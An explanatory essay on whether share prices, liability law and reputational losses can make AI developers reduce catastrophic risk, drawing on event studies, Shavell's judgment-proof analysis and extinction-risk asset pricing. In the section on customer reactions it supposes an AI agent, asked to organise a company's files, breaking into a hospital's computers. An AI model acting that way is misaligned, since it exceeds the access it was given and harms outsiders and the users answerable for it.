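# Can capital markets price and restrain the risk that AI companies cause a catastrophe?

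## What would have to be true for a share price to make an AI company safer?

Companies raise money in capital markets by selling shares and bonds, which investors then trade with one another. The companies that train the most capable AI models (developers, for short) depend heavily on these markets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 with nearly $900 billion of computing commitments outstanding, some of which depend on financing it does not control, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. In its prospectus, the legal document that describes the offer to buyers, Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it.

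Would investors who have read such a warning pay less for a developer that runs a greater risk of mass harm, and would that lead the developer to run less risk? Investors *price* a risk when a change in it changes what they will pay for a share, bond or insurance contract. Pricing can occur without *market discipline*, and vice versa, because market discipline is a change in a company's conduct that investors bring about through prices, votes or a refusal to fund the company.

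### What goes into a share price

A share is a claim on part of the cash that a company will pay its owners over its life. Money next year is worth less than money today, so investors discount each expected payment at a yearly rate, r. If E(C₁) is the cash they expect per share in the first year, E(C₂) in the second and so on, the share is worth

P = E(C₁)/(1 + r) + E(C₂)/(1 + r)² + E(C₃)/(1 + r)³ + …

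A hypothetical company that will pay $10 a share every year forever is worth $125 a share at a discount rate of 8%. If each year also brings a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the company and ends the payments, the expected payment shrinks every year and the value falls to $110. A safety measure that halves the risk, to 0.5% a year, raises the value to about $117.

That gain of $7 is the most that shareholders, thinking only of their money, would spend on the measure. If it costs $5 a share, they want it. If it costs $9, perhaps because it delays a profitable product, they do not, and the danger remains even though the share price fully reflects it. Investors may also press for more caution without affecting the price, as when a pension fund votes for it on grounds that the price never reflects.

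The discount rate also matters, because it includes a *risk premium*, the extra expected return that investors demand for holding an asset that does badly when times are bad. Suppose that two shares each have an even chance of paying $100 or nothing next year, but one pays in a boom and the other in a slump. Both have an expected payment of $50. Because people want money more in a slump, the boom share might sell for $45 and the slump share for $55, ignoring interest. A buyer of the boom share expects to make $5 on $45, which is the risk premium. The risk of an accident that would ruin both a developer and the wider economy should therefore lower the developer's share price by more than the accident's probability alone would justify.

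All this describes what a share is worth to someone who knows the odds. The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama put in its standard form in 1970, connects that value to actual prices. The version that matters for AI risk holds that share prices reflect all public information, because traders can profit when they don't. A trader who sees from public facts that a $125 share is worth $110 can sell it, or borrow shares, sell them and buy them back later for less, and this selling pushes the price towards $110. Economists still argue about how far the hypothesis holds. It does not cover the results of internal safety tests that only a developer's staff have seen. It also does not imply that investors' estimate of a danger is correct, only that nobody can easily beat it with public information.

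### Five steps from harm to caution

For a share price to make a developer safer, five things have to hold together:

1. Harm to other people becomes a cost to the company, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a government order to stop.
2. Investors can see the risk of that harm before it happens, and can tell a careful developer from a careless one.
3. The price moves when the risk changes.
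4. The company's managers care about the price.
5. They respond by changing the dangerous conduct, and not by concealing it or by spending the same effort on something else that lifts the price.

Weakness at one step carries over to the next. Suppose a practice causes $100 million of expected harm in total. Courts and customers would pass $20 million of that back to the company, and investors notice only half of that amount, so the company's value falls by $10 million. Managers who cared only about the share price would pay up to $10 million to end the practice. They would reject a $30 million remedy that the rest of society would consider well worth the money.

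Most of the loss in that example occurs at the start, through what economists call an *externality*. This is a cost that a company's activity puts on outsiders, or third parties (people who are not its customers, workers, lenders or shareholders), and that the company does not pay. For example, a dye works that empties its vats into a river may ruin the fishery downstream. Unless somebody makes the dye works pay, the fishermen's loss does not appear in its accounts and so does not lower its share price.

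*Limited liability*, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, caps any losses that do reach them. Someone who bought one Anthropic share at the offer price of $83 can lose at most $83. If a court awarded damages worth more than everything the company owned, that shareholder would owe nothing more, and the unpaid part of the award would not deter anyone.

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, writing for Project Syndicate, grants that lawmakers had a good reason for the rule, since it encouraged people to invest in risky ventures whose inventions would benefit society. But she objects that it also lets shareholders profit from the harm companies do, and she points to the healthy share prices of companies that pollute, push addictive painkillers or build unsafe aircraft. She asks whether markets are wrong or the warning signs are false. The explanation that best fits her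 own argument is that prices may track shareholders' cash quite accurately but leave out everyone else's losses. Her examples can't settle this, because a share that is doing well might have done even better without the lawsuits.

### How investors' displeasure reaches managers

When one investor sells a share to another at a lower price, the company loses no money. To make the company safer, the fall in price has to influence its managers in some other way.

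A share price affects a company most directly through the cost of new capital. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. At half that price, it would have had to sell twice as many to raise the same sum, leaving its existing owners with a smaller percentage of the company. This matters most to companies that spend more than they earn. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, now also owns the AI developer xAI. It made $19.6 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, $16.4 billion of them in AI, against a net income of $4.4 billion (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Weak demand for new shares would matter less to Alphabet and Meta, which can draw on large advertising profits.

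Paying managers in shares ties their wealth to the share price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall from that price would cost them about $15 billion. The incentive extends well beyond the founders. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026) reports an estimate by Hill, a platform that tracks private companies' shares, that about 96% of the staff held more than $1 million in stock at the offer price. But these holdings reward staff for whatever raises the share price. If investors welcome an early release more than they fear an accident, the holdings give staff a reason to favour the early release.

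Shareholders can also vote to replace directors or pass resolutions, but a company's founders may have limited that power in advance. Weinberg and Pau's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (2026) reported in August, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic was preparing a class of stock with extra votes for Amodei and other co-founders, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. A long-term trust already controlled who sat on the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Such arrangements weaken shareholders who want more caution as well as those who want more speed.

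Takeovers depend on votes too. If poor management lowers a company's share price, a buyer can in principle acquire the company cheaply and replace its managers. Shares with extra votes can block this, and few buyers could afford a developer worth more than a trillion dollars.

Unlike shareholders, lenders earn only interest however well a borrower does, so they have reason to focus on how it might fail. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) describes a $10 billion loan to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, with terms tied to the value of shares in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. If that value falls significantly, SoftBank may have to put up collateral or repay early. These terms put pressure on SoftBank and only indirectly on OpenAI, and they are triggered by a fall in share value, whatever its cause, rather than by a lapse in safety. Lenders could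 write terms about conduct, such as a duty to admit outside safety inspectors. They may be able to do so with Anthropic, since Amodei has said he hopes to borrow at some point.

### Disasters that markets outlive and disasters that they do not

A *survivable catastrophe* is a disaster that causes very large losses but leaves courts, companies and markets working. An AI-assisted attack that cut off electricity across several countries for a month would probably qualify. People would sue, governments would fine or close the company responsible, and investors who had sold its shares beforehand would be better off than those who had kept them. All five steps can operate in such a case, but people disagree about how strongly.

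A *terminal catastrophe* is one after which no one can enforce, pay or benefit from a financial claim. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a lasting collapse of law and money would have the same effect on a shareholder. Share prices would struggle to reflect this risk even without limited liability. An investor who foresaw the disaster and sold in time would have nowhere to spend the proceeds, so the profit motive that is supposed to make prices accurate is much weaker. Making developers liable for every dollar of harm would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce payment.

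The same habits at an AI developer may raise the odds of both a ruinous lawsuit and an accident that causes extinction. A developer that tightened control over its models for fear of the lawsuit might also make extinction less likely, even if no investor had considered it. The extent of this overlap is uncertain, because precautions against embarrassing and expensive failures may not prevent the worst one.

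### Which developers investors can buy

As of December 2026, Anthropic is the only leading AI developer listed as a company of its own. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put its market value at roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December. Investors can buy xAI only as part of SpaceX, which IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype* says listed on 12 June and is now examining a merger with the carmaker Tesla. The AI units of Meta and of Google's owner, Alphabet, are also parts of much broader businesses. OpenAI remains private, though Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) mentions reports that it is considering a 2027 listing. For now, the closest substitute for an OpenAI share is a share in one of its listed owners. SoftBank has about 13%. Microsoft had 24% in September,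 according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), and earned almost 11% of its revenue that quarter from its dealings with OpenAI.

These mixtures make a share price harder to interpret. SpaceX's AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than half the group's revenue, but Sriram notes that most of the AI revenue came from renting out computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google. A scandal over xAI's own Grok models might barely move SpaceX's share price, while SpaceX could lose an important customer if an accident shut down Anthropic.

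### Reading a price reaction

The usual way to find out whether investors care about a piece of news is an *event study*, a test of whether prices moved unusually around its date. The researcher fixes the day on which the news became public, then uses earlier trading, often several months of it, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. What is left over on the day is the *abnormal return*:

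abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average drift. SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% on 20 November, the day after the debut of Anthropic, a major rival of a company SoftBank had invested in. Technology shares were also falling across Asia. If SoftBank had a β of 1.5 and the index dropped 4% (both numbers are invented), the market would account for a 6% fall, and the abnormal return, with α at zero, would be −8.5%.

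Even a clean abnormal return may have several causes. At one point on 3 December Anthropic was up about 8.6% while the Nasdaq Composite index was up about 0.1%, according to the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape in *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. If the share normally moved one for one with the index, that is an abnormal return of about 8.5%, though a share that has traded for only two weeks has no reliable β. Investors were considering the company's support for new encryption standards, its recent research on attacks against existing ones, and a forecast from the bank J.P. Morgan that the share could join the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds copy. No calculation on a single day's prices can separate the effects of these.

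Ordinary volatility also makes it hard to tell whether a piece of news moved the price. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day and touched $73.85 six days later. Even if they settle down and the standard deviation of their daily abnormal return (the typical size of an unexplained move) is 4%, one piece of news would have to shift the price by about 8%, or $130 billion on a market value of $1.63 trillion, before a researcher could rule out chance at the conventional 5% level. Averaging over sixteen similar events would lower the threshold to 2%.

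An event study also detects only changes in what investors believe. Investors who bought Anthropic at $83 already had the prospectus, which warned about unpredictable AI. A later speech repeating that warning should leave the price unchanged, whether they allowed for the danger when they bought or have ignored it all along.

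## How much of the harm would come back to shareholders?

A developer that harms outsiders can lose money if courts order it to pay damages or customers take their business elsewhere.

### Damages larger than the company

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how people and companies behave when they are *judgment-proof*, meaning that they could not pay the full damages a court might award against them. He pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. Likewise, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

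In Shavell's model, a company chooses a level of care that costs it x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the accident would do harm H, the total cost to society is

x + p(x) × H

This is the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. It is lowest at the point where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. Now suppose that the law imposes *strict liability*, under which whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. A company worth V then faces a cost of

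x + p(x) × min(H, V)

where min(H, V) is the smaller of the harm and the company's value. If the company is worth more than the harm, the two expressions are the same, and its owners want as much care as society does. If it is worth less, they want too little, and the owners of a company with very few assets want none.

For a listed company, V is best read as the market value of its shares, since that is what shareholders can lose. Victims might collect much less, because a developer's share price includes profits that investors expect from future products, and those profits could vanish after a disaster.

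Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, a little less than Anthropic in early December 2026, and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A safety measure costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance. It would reduce the expected harm by 0.5% of $10 trillion, or $50 billion a year, so it is well worth buying from society's point of view. But the shareholders can lose only $1.5 trillion, so the measure would save them at most $7.5 billion a year, less than its cost, and they would reject it.

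If a catastrophe did $500 billion of harm, full liability would align shareholders' interests with society's. Halving the chance of it would save society and the shareholders $2.5 billion a year each, so both would accept a measure costing $2 billion and reject one costing $20 billion. The shareholders of a smaller developer, worth $100 billion, would save only $0.5 billion by halving the same risk, so they would refuse to spend the $2 billion.

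| Value of the developer | Harm if an accident happens | Society's yearly saving from halving a 1% risk | Most that shareholders save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $10 trillion | $50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Very high valuations help because they give shareholders more to lose. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues that no single AI company could cover the damages from a sufficiently catastrophic event. For comparison, it cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Anthropic's market value on 3 December was about 13 times the Katrina estimate and a tenth of the pandemic estimate. Fear of damages could in principle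 lead its shareholders to want enough protection against an accident on the scale of Katrina, but they would want far too little against one on the scale of the pandemic.

Most accident law relies on *negligence* rather than strict liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell shows that this gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care, because enough care frees them from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Suppose the courts would require the safety measure in the $10 trillion example. Without it, shareholders have a 1% chance each year of losing $1.5 trillion, an expected loss of $15 billion. With it, they face no liability. They would therefore pay up to $15 billion a year for the measure, twice as much as under strict liability. They would still reject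 this measure, which costs $20 billion, but they would accept one that costs $12 billion.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) qualifies Shavell's comparison of the two rules, which assumes that care takes effort but no money. If care does cost money and an accident bankrupts the company, whatever it spent on care would otherwise have gone to the victims, so its owners in effect pay for care only in years without an accident. For a developer with a 0.5% chance of an accident, this lowers the expected cost to the owners of a $20 billion measure by only about $0.1 billion.

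Under a negligence rule, a developer that has met the courts' standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, however much money it has. In the $10 trillion example, the remaining 0.5% risk costs outsiders an expected $50 billion a year. If the product brings its users and the developer only $30 billion a year in benefits, society would be better off without it, but negligence gives the shareholders no reason to withdraw it. The rule also depends on courts knowing how much care is enough, which is hard to judge when the developers themselves disagree.

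### Why a share resembles an option

An *option* gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Someone with an option to buy a house for $300,000 can make $100,000 if the house turns out to be worth $400,000. If it is worth only $100,000, they can decline to buy it and lose only what they paid for the option.

Shareholders are in a similar position. If a company has assets worth A, and owes L to its lenders, its suppliers and the people it has harmed, the shareholders' stake is worth

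max(A − L, 0)

They keep everything above L, without any upper limit. If A is less than L, limited liability allows them to walk away.

This can make a riskier project more attractive than a safer one, even when it is worse overall. Suppose that the $1.5 trillion developer can release a model in two ways. A slow release would add $50 billion to the company's value for certain. A fast release would add $100 billion with a probability of 99%, but would cause $10 trillion of harm with a probability of 1%. For the shareholders, the expected gain from the fast release, in billions of dollars, is

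0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,500 = 84

They would choose the fast release. But if the calculation includes all of the harm, the result is

0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −1

The fast release does slightly more harm than good, while the slow one would have brought a gain of $50 billion.

Now suppose the accident would do $20 trillion of harm. The expected result for society falls to a loss of $101 billion, but the shareholders' expected gain is still $84 billion. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, its shareholders have no financial reason to make it less severe. They might pay to prevent accidents, but they would pay nothing for an emergency shutdown system that could reduce the harm from $20 trillion to $5 trillion, because they would lose everything in either case.

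Owners can also reduce the amount they leave at risk. *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic 2018) notes that investors can withdraw profits from a business as they build up and keep them somewhere safer. A large group can put a hazardous project into a subsidiary with few assets of its own. Courts can sometimes make the parent company pay, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*, but they seldom do. Developers spending most of their money on computing have little to pay out in dividends, so withdrawals would matter more if these developers became steadily profitable.

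These calculations assume that investors care only about the average outcome, but many also dislike risk, which makes the fast release less attractive to them. Managers may be even more cautious. Anthropic's founders have a fortune invested in one company, while an index fund that loses its whole stake in Anthropic still has its other investments. A higher valuation also reduces the expected gain from the fast release, which would be $98 billion for a developer worth $100 billion and $84 billion for the developer worth $1.5 trillion. Both would still prefer the fast release to the slow one.

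### What victims would have to prove

The analysis so far assumes that the developer pays damages whenever the law's standard of care requires it to, but victims may fail to prove that the developer was responsible. Friedman proposes that AI companies share any damages that one of them cannot pay, but concedes that this would have little effect if courts rarely found any of them liable.

Suppose that q is the chance that a developer which has caused harm will have to pay for it. The shareholders' expected loss is then

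p(x) × q × min(H, V)

If q is one in five, halving the risk of a $500 billion accident saves shareholders only $0.5 billion a year, even though the $1.5 trillion developer could afford the full damages. They would no longer pay for the $2 billion measure.

One obstacle to recovering damages is proving causation. In American and English law, victims must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. Suppose terrorist groups would each have had a 30% chance of building a working weapon with textbooks alone, and help from an AI model raised this to 40%. Three-quarters of the successful attacks would then have succeeded anyway. If courts applied the usual test to each attack, every claim could fail, even though the model's help caused a quarter of the harm. The developer would then pay no damages, and liability would give its shareholders no reason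 to care about the extra attacks.

The problem is worse with *open-weight* models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. After that, the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. Victims may be unable to find out which model an attacker used. Even if they can, the attacker may have retrained it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can then argue that somebody else made the dangerous version.

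A developer may not be held liable when someone misuses its model, even if the model stays on the developer's own computers. Courts often hold only the criminal responsible for a deliberate crime that a company's carelessness made possible. They are less likely to do so if the company could have foreseen the crime, so a developer's safety tests and the warnings in its prospectus might help victims by showing that it knew of the danger. This also gives developers a reason to avoid tests whose results could be used against them.

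Even if victims proved all of this, they could not recover some of their losses. Courts generally refuse to compensate a business for income it loses through someone else's carelessness unless the accident injured someone in the business or damaged its property. Such lost income could make up much of the total loss from a month without electricity.

Limits on damages matter less as the disaster grows. If the courts allowed claims for only 30% of a $10 trillion loss, the award would be $3 trillion, still twice the value of the developer in the example, and the shareholders would lose everything. They might also lose everything without a trial, because a government could close the company straight after the disaster. But a government could rescue the developer if the country's army or banks depended on its models. Simkovic notes that large enough losses have led to bailouts in other industries.

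### Should shareholders pay the rest?

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed removing the limit on shareholders' liability for *torts*, which are civil wrongs such as negligently injuring someone, but keeping the limit for ordinary debts. A bank that lends to a risky company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a personal guarantee, while people whom the company poisons had no chance to negotiate.

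One argument for limited liability is that shareholders would otherwise have to worry about each other's wealth. If a court could collect all the damages from whichever shareholder was richest, a share would be a much worse investment for a rich person than for a poor one, and shares would be harder to trade. To avoid this, Hansmann and Kraakman proposed dividing the unpaid damages in proportion to shareholdings, so that someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of them, whatever the other shareholders could afford.

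In the $10 trillion example, the developer's own value would cover at most $1.5 trillion, leaving $8.5 trillion for the shareholders to pay. Besides losing the value of their shares, they would each owe about $5.70 for every dollar of shares they had held before the accident. Investors who expected such bills would pay less for shares in a dangerous developer. Halving the risk would now save them the full $50 billion a year, so they would want the developer to buy the $20 billion measure.

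Critics doubted that anyone could collect the money. Janet Cooper Alexander, a specialist in court procedure, argued in 1992 that American state courts would often have no authority over shareholders who lived elsewhere and whose only connection to the state was owning part of a company that operated there. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that legislation could deal with the procedural obstacles. But Joseph Grundfest, a scholar of securities law, pointed out the same year that financial markets could work around the rule. Foreign investors and shell companies with few assets could hold the shares beyond the courts' reach and pass the gains on to wealthy investors through separate contracts.

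Grundfest's objection seems especially serious for AI developers, whose shares investors around the world can buy. Better procedure also would not help if a disaster were so large that shareholders were judgment-proof too. A pension fund with 1% of the developer in the example would owe $85 billion, and many funds do not have that much. The disaster might also have destroyed much of the shareholders' other wealth. Unlimited liability would probably work best for harm a few times the company's value, not for harm that approaches the wealth of all its owners.

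Simkovic also thinks the main problem with unlimited liability is collecting from shareholders, and would instead charge companies in advance for limited liability. Companies that believed their business was safe could avoid the charge by accepting unlimited liability, while those that knew it was dangerous would pay. If most companies in an industry paid, regulators would learn that insiders considered the industry risky, and could investigate it or raise the charge. Simkovic expects companies to choose honestly, because each gets the full benefit of its own choice but shares the burden of later regulation with its competitors. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because there are only a few leading developers and each would bear a large share of the burden of any regulation its choice led to.

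### Lost business when the victims are outsiders

Causing harm can cost a company more than the damages it pays. Customers may buy less, suppliers may demand payment in advance, and lenders may charge more. Economists estimate this *reputational loss* by using an event study to measure how much value a company lost when its misconduct became public, then subtracting the fines, damages and clean-up costs. The remainder is their estimate of the business that investors expect the company to lose.

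Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) applied this method to companies that had broken environmental laws. It found that the companies lost significant market value, but the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured returns over two days around the first press report. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when that report was of an allegation and 1.58% when it was of formal charges.

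The researchers had penalty figures for 148 cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million, both in 2000 dollars. According to Mirova, these costs averaged 2.26% of the companies' market value, while the average fall in share value was 0.62%. The costs were therefore more than enough to explain the fall without any reputational loss. After excluding cases the press first reported at settlement, when some investors may already have known about them, the researchers could attribute about a fifth of the fall to reputation, but this was too little to distinguish from zero. Share value fell more at companies that went on to pay larger fines or damages, but the type of harm made no clear difference.

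Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational loss on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to companies' market value, which suggests they would be a weaker deterrent for companies as large as today's AI developers. An earlier working paper, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), found that penalties varied unpredictably and had no significant relation to company size. A fine of $13.2 million would cost a company worth $1.3 billion about 1% of its value, but would cost Anthropic less than a thousandth of 1%.

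Flammer (2013) found that share prices fell on news of environmental harm and rose on news of environmentally friendly projects, and argued that the value of a good environmental record depends partly on society's norms. But the falls may reflect only the fines that investors expected. Stricter norms do not seem to have made customers more likely to leave, because Brady and colleagues found no larger reputational loss in their newer data.

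These estimates are less certain when an investigation becomes public in stages, because the share price may have fallen long before the court announces a penalty. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoids much of this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and 2011. British financial regulators usually said nothing about a case until they had finished it, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned nearly all of the legal cost on a single day.

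Of 341 enforcement announcements, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. The researchers removed cases in which news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands, or other news about the company might have affected the share price, which left 40. In 26 of them the company had harmed its customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable mortgage products or delaying important announcements. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for instance through weak controls against money laundering or attempts to manipulate the market.

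| Average, as % of company value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to outsiders (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 | none (a gain of 0.43) |

The gain after harm to outsiders was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was. Larger fines don't explain the difference, because the companies that harmed outsiders paid slightly more in fines. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was 1.41% of company value. Armour and colleagues describe reputational losses as nearly nine times the size of the fines. Their averages match that ratio for fines alone, but it drops to about five when compensation is added to the fines.

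With only fourteen cases, the margin of error is wide enough that the results are compatible with an average fall of about 2% after harm to outsiders. The harm was also hard to see. A bank that fails to check its customers' identities may help a criminal, but newspapers can't show the victims as they could after an explosion. The study is therefore better evidence that investors ignore technical breaches than that they would ignore a disaster. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers argued that regulators should impose much greater penalties for harm to outsiders because the market adds so little penalty of its own.

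### When the victims are customers or investors

The British results for customers and investors match what other researchers have found. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts, which harms people who buy their shares. They estimated that these companies lost over 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. A lender who learns that a borrower has falsified its accounts has reason to charge more interest, whether or not the lender disapproves of fraud in general.

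Airline crashes are a closer comparison for AI, because they involve physical danger. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, found that share prices fell significantly after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. They attributed part of the fall to higher insurance premiums and the rest to lost goodwill. Horror alone would not produce this pattern, because any fatal crash is horrifying. A pilot's error suggests that the airline trains its pilots badly, and that passengers on its next flight may be in danger. Passengers can infer much less about an airline from a crash caused by a fault outside its control.

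In all these cases, people seem to punish a company mainly when its misconduct shows a danger to them. A chemical company that pollutes a river may still sell good chemicals, so its customers may have no reason of their own to leave.

### Would AI customers leave?

No study has yet measured how business customers respond when an AI model causes a disaster for outsiders. The older evidence suggests their response would depend on how the harm came about.

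Suppose a company asks an AI agent to organise its files, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer's other customers would have good reason to worry, because the same agent has access to their files and a court might hold them responsible for what it does on their behalf. Many would restrict its access or try a competitor's model. Although the victims aren't customers, the accident shows that the product is unreliable, much as a crash caused by pilot error shows that an airline is unreliable.

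If a criminal had used the model to help design a biological weapon, however, a law firm that uses it to check contracts would learn little about how well it checks them. Some customers would still leave on principle, or to avoid being publicly associated with the developer. But if the developer responded by making the model refuse more questions about biology, a drug company could find it less useful and switch to a competitor with looser rules, in which case commercial pressure would discourage caution.

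Customers also need a better alternative. If they believe one developer's models are unusually dangerous, they can switch to another's, and many businesses already use models from several companies. But if they conclude all the leading models have the same weakness, they have no reason to prefer a competitor. They might use AI less, which would hurt careful and careless developers alike, or carry on as before. Businesses that have built their software around one model may also take months to replace it.

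A developer that had caused many deaths could also lose money because some skilled researchers, who are hard to replace, would refuse to work for it. But a researcher with valuable stock in the company, as most of Anthropic's staff have, may prefer to stay and argue for changes.

Even a clear loss of business might not give shareholders reason to spend much on safety. Armour and colleagues found that companies that harmed customers or investors suffered an average reputational loss of 2.31% of their value. For a developer worth $1.63 trillion, that would cost shareholders about $38 billion. Halving a 1% yearly chance of that loss would be worth about $190 million a year to them. The true figure could be lower, because larger companies in the British cases tended to lose a smaller share of their value to reputational damage. It could also be far higher, because none of those cases involved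 mass deaths, and a developer that caused mass deaths might lose nearly all its customers.

But if damages would already bankrupt the developer, losing its customers too would not add to its shareholders' losses. In the $10 trillion example, halving the risk would still save them at most $7.5 billion a year, even if every customer left.

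## How would a market price a disaster that leaves no one to pay or be paid?

Damages, lost customers and government closures can cost shareholders money only if the world carries on after the accident. To work out what happens to prices when it might not, economists use a more general version of the formula for a share's value:

price = expected value of (discount factor × payoff)

The *discount factor* is the value today of one unit of money in a given future state of the world. It is high in hard times, when people badly need money, and low in good times. In the earlier example, two shares each had an even chance of paying $100. Discount factors of 0.90 in the boom and 1.10 in the slump would give their prices of $45 and $55.

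### A discount factor of zero

A claim that pays only after human extinction is worth nothing today because nobody would be left to spend the payment, which makes the discount factor for that state zero. If people survived but law and money did not, the payoff would be zero because nobody could enforce the claim. A claim that pays only in either state is worthless because its value depends on the discount factor multiplied by the payoff.

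Economists usually assume that the discount factor is never zero, because otherwise an investor could get a chance of a payment for free. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain that this assumption might fail if AI causes human extinction or makes everyone so rich that an extra dollar has no value to anyone.

They then compare the prices of two assets, A and B, that pay out on the same future date. Let π be the chance that a terminal catastrophe happens before that date, and let m be the discount factor if it does not. The ratio of the two prices is

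price of A / price of B = [(1 − π) × E(m × A, given survival)] / [(1 − π) × E(m × B, given survival)]

The (1 − π) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose a developer and a grocery chain will each make a single payment to shareholders in ten years, and the claims to those payments would sell for $60 and $30 if there were no risk of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction within the ten years lowers the prices to $54 and $27. The developer's claim is still worth twice the grocer's, even if everyone knows the developer is the source of the danger.

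The result holds only if investors' beliefs about the surviving world stay the same. News of a dangerous new model might also persuade them that the developer will earn more if all goes well, which would move the ratio. But that change would come from expected profits, and comparing the two prices still could not reveal what investors think of π.

### The same penalty for the developer and the grocer

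Shares pay out year after year, so the risk builds up over time. If a company's yearly dividend D grows at a rate g, and investors require a return of r, its share is worth D/(r − g). With a yearly extinction chance of δ, the value falls to approximately

D/(r + δ − g)

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which the median answer from machine-learning researchers was a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Spread over a decade, that would be about 1% a year.

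| Share price as a multiple of the dividend | No extinction risk | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r − g = 4% | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| r − g = 2% | 50 | 40 | 33 |

If r − g is 4% for both the developer and the grocery chain, a 1% annual risk of catastrophe takes a fifth off the share price of each. If r − g is 2% for a company, perhaps because investors expect faster growth, its shares lose a third of their value. The loss is larger when more of the profits arrive later. A forestry company that will sell its timber in 30 years has a 26% chance of never selling it, while a developer that expects to make its money within five years has only a 5% chance of not making it. The developer's recklessness would therefore reduce the forestry company's share price far more than the developer's.

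Extinction risk lowers the value of the developer's shares, so its shareholders would gain if the risk fell. Halving a 1% yearly risk raises the multiple from 20 to 22, which would add over $150 billion to the value of a developer worth $1.5 trillion. But shareholders may still gain from a decision that raises the risk. Suppose a fast release would permanently raise the developer's profits by 5% and add 0.1 percentage points to the 1% yearly risk. The multiple falls from 20 to 19.6 for every company with the same r − g. The grocery chain's shares drop by 2%, while the developer's rise by 3% because its extra profit more than offsets the lower multiple.

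An event study would make the release look even better. The market as a whole has just fallen by about 2%, so the developer's abnormal return comes out at roughly +5%. That is the value of the profits alone, because everybody shares the danger and subtracting the market's return removes it.

The general fall of 2% would be easy to overlook on a busy day, but with 8 billion people alive, an extra 0.1% chance of extinction each year means 8 million expected deaths a year. A post on the economics site Econlib (2017) warned on similar grounds that a small market reaction to a risk of apocalypse should not reassure anyone.

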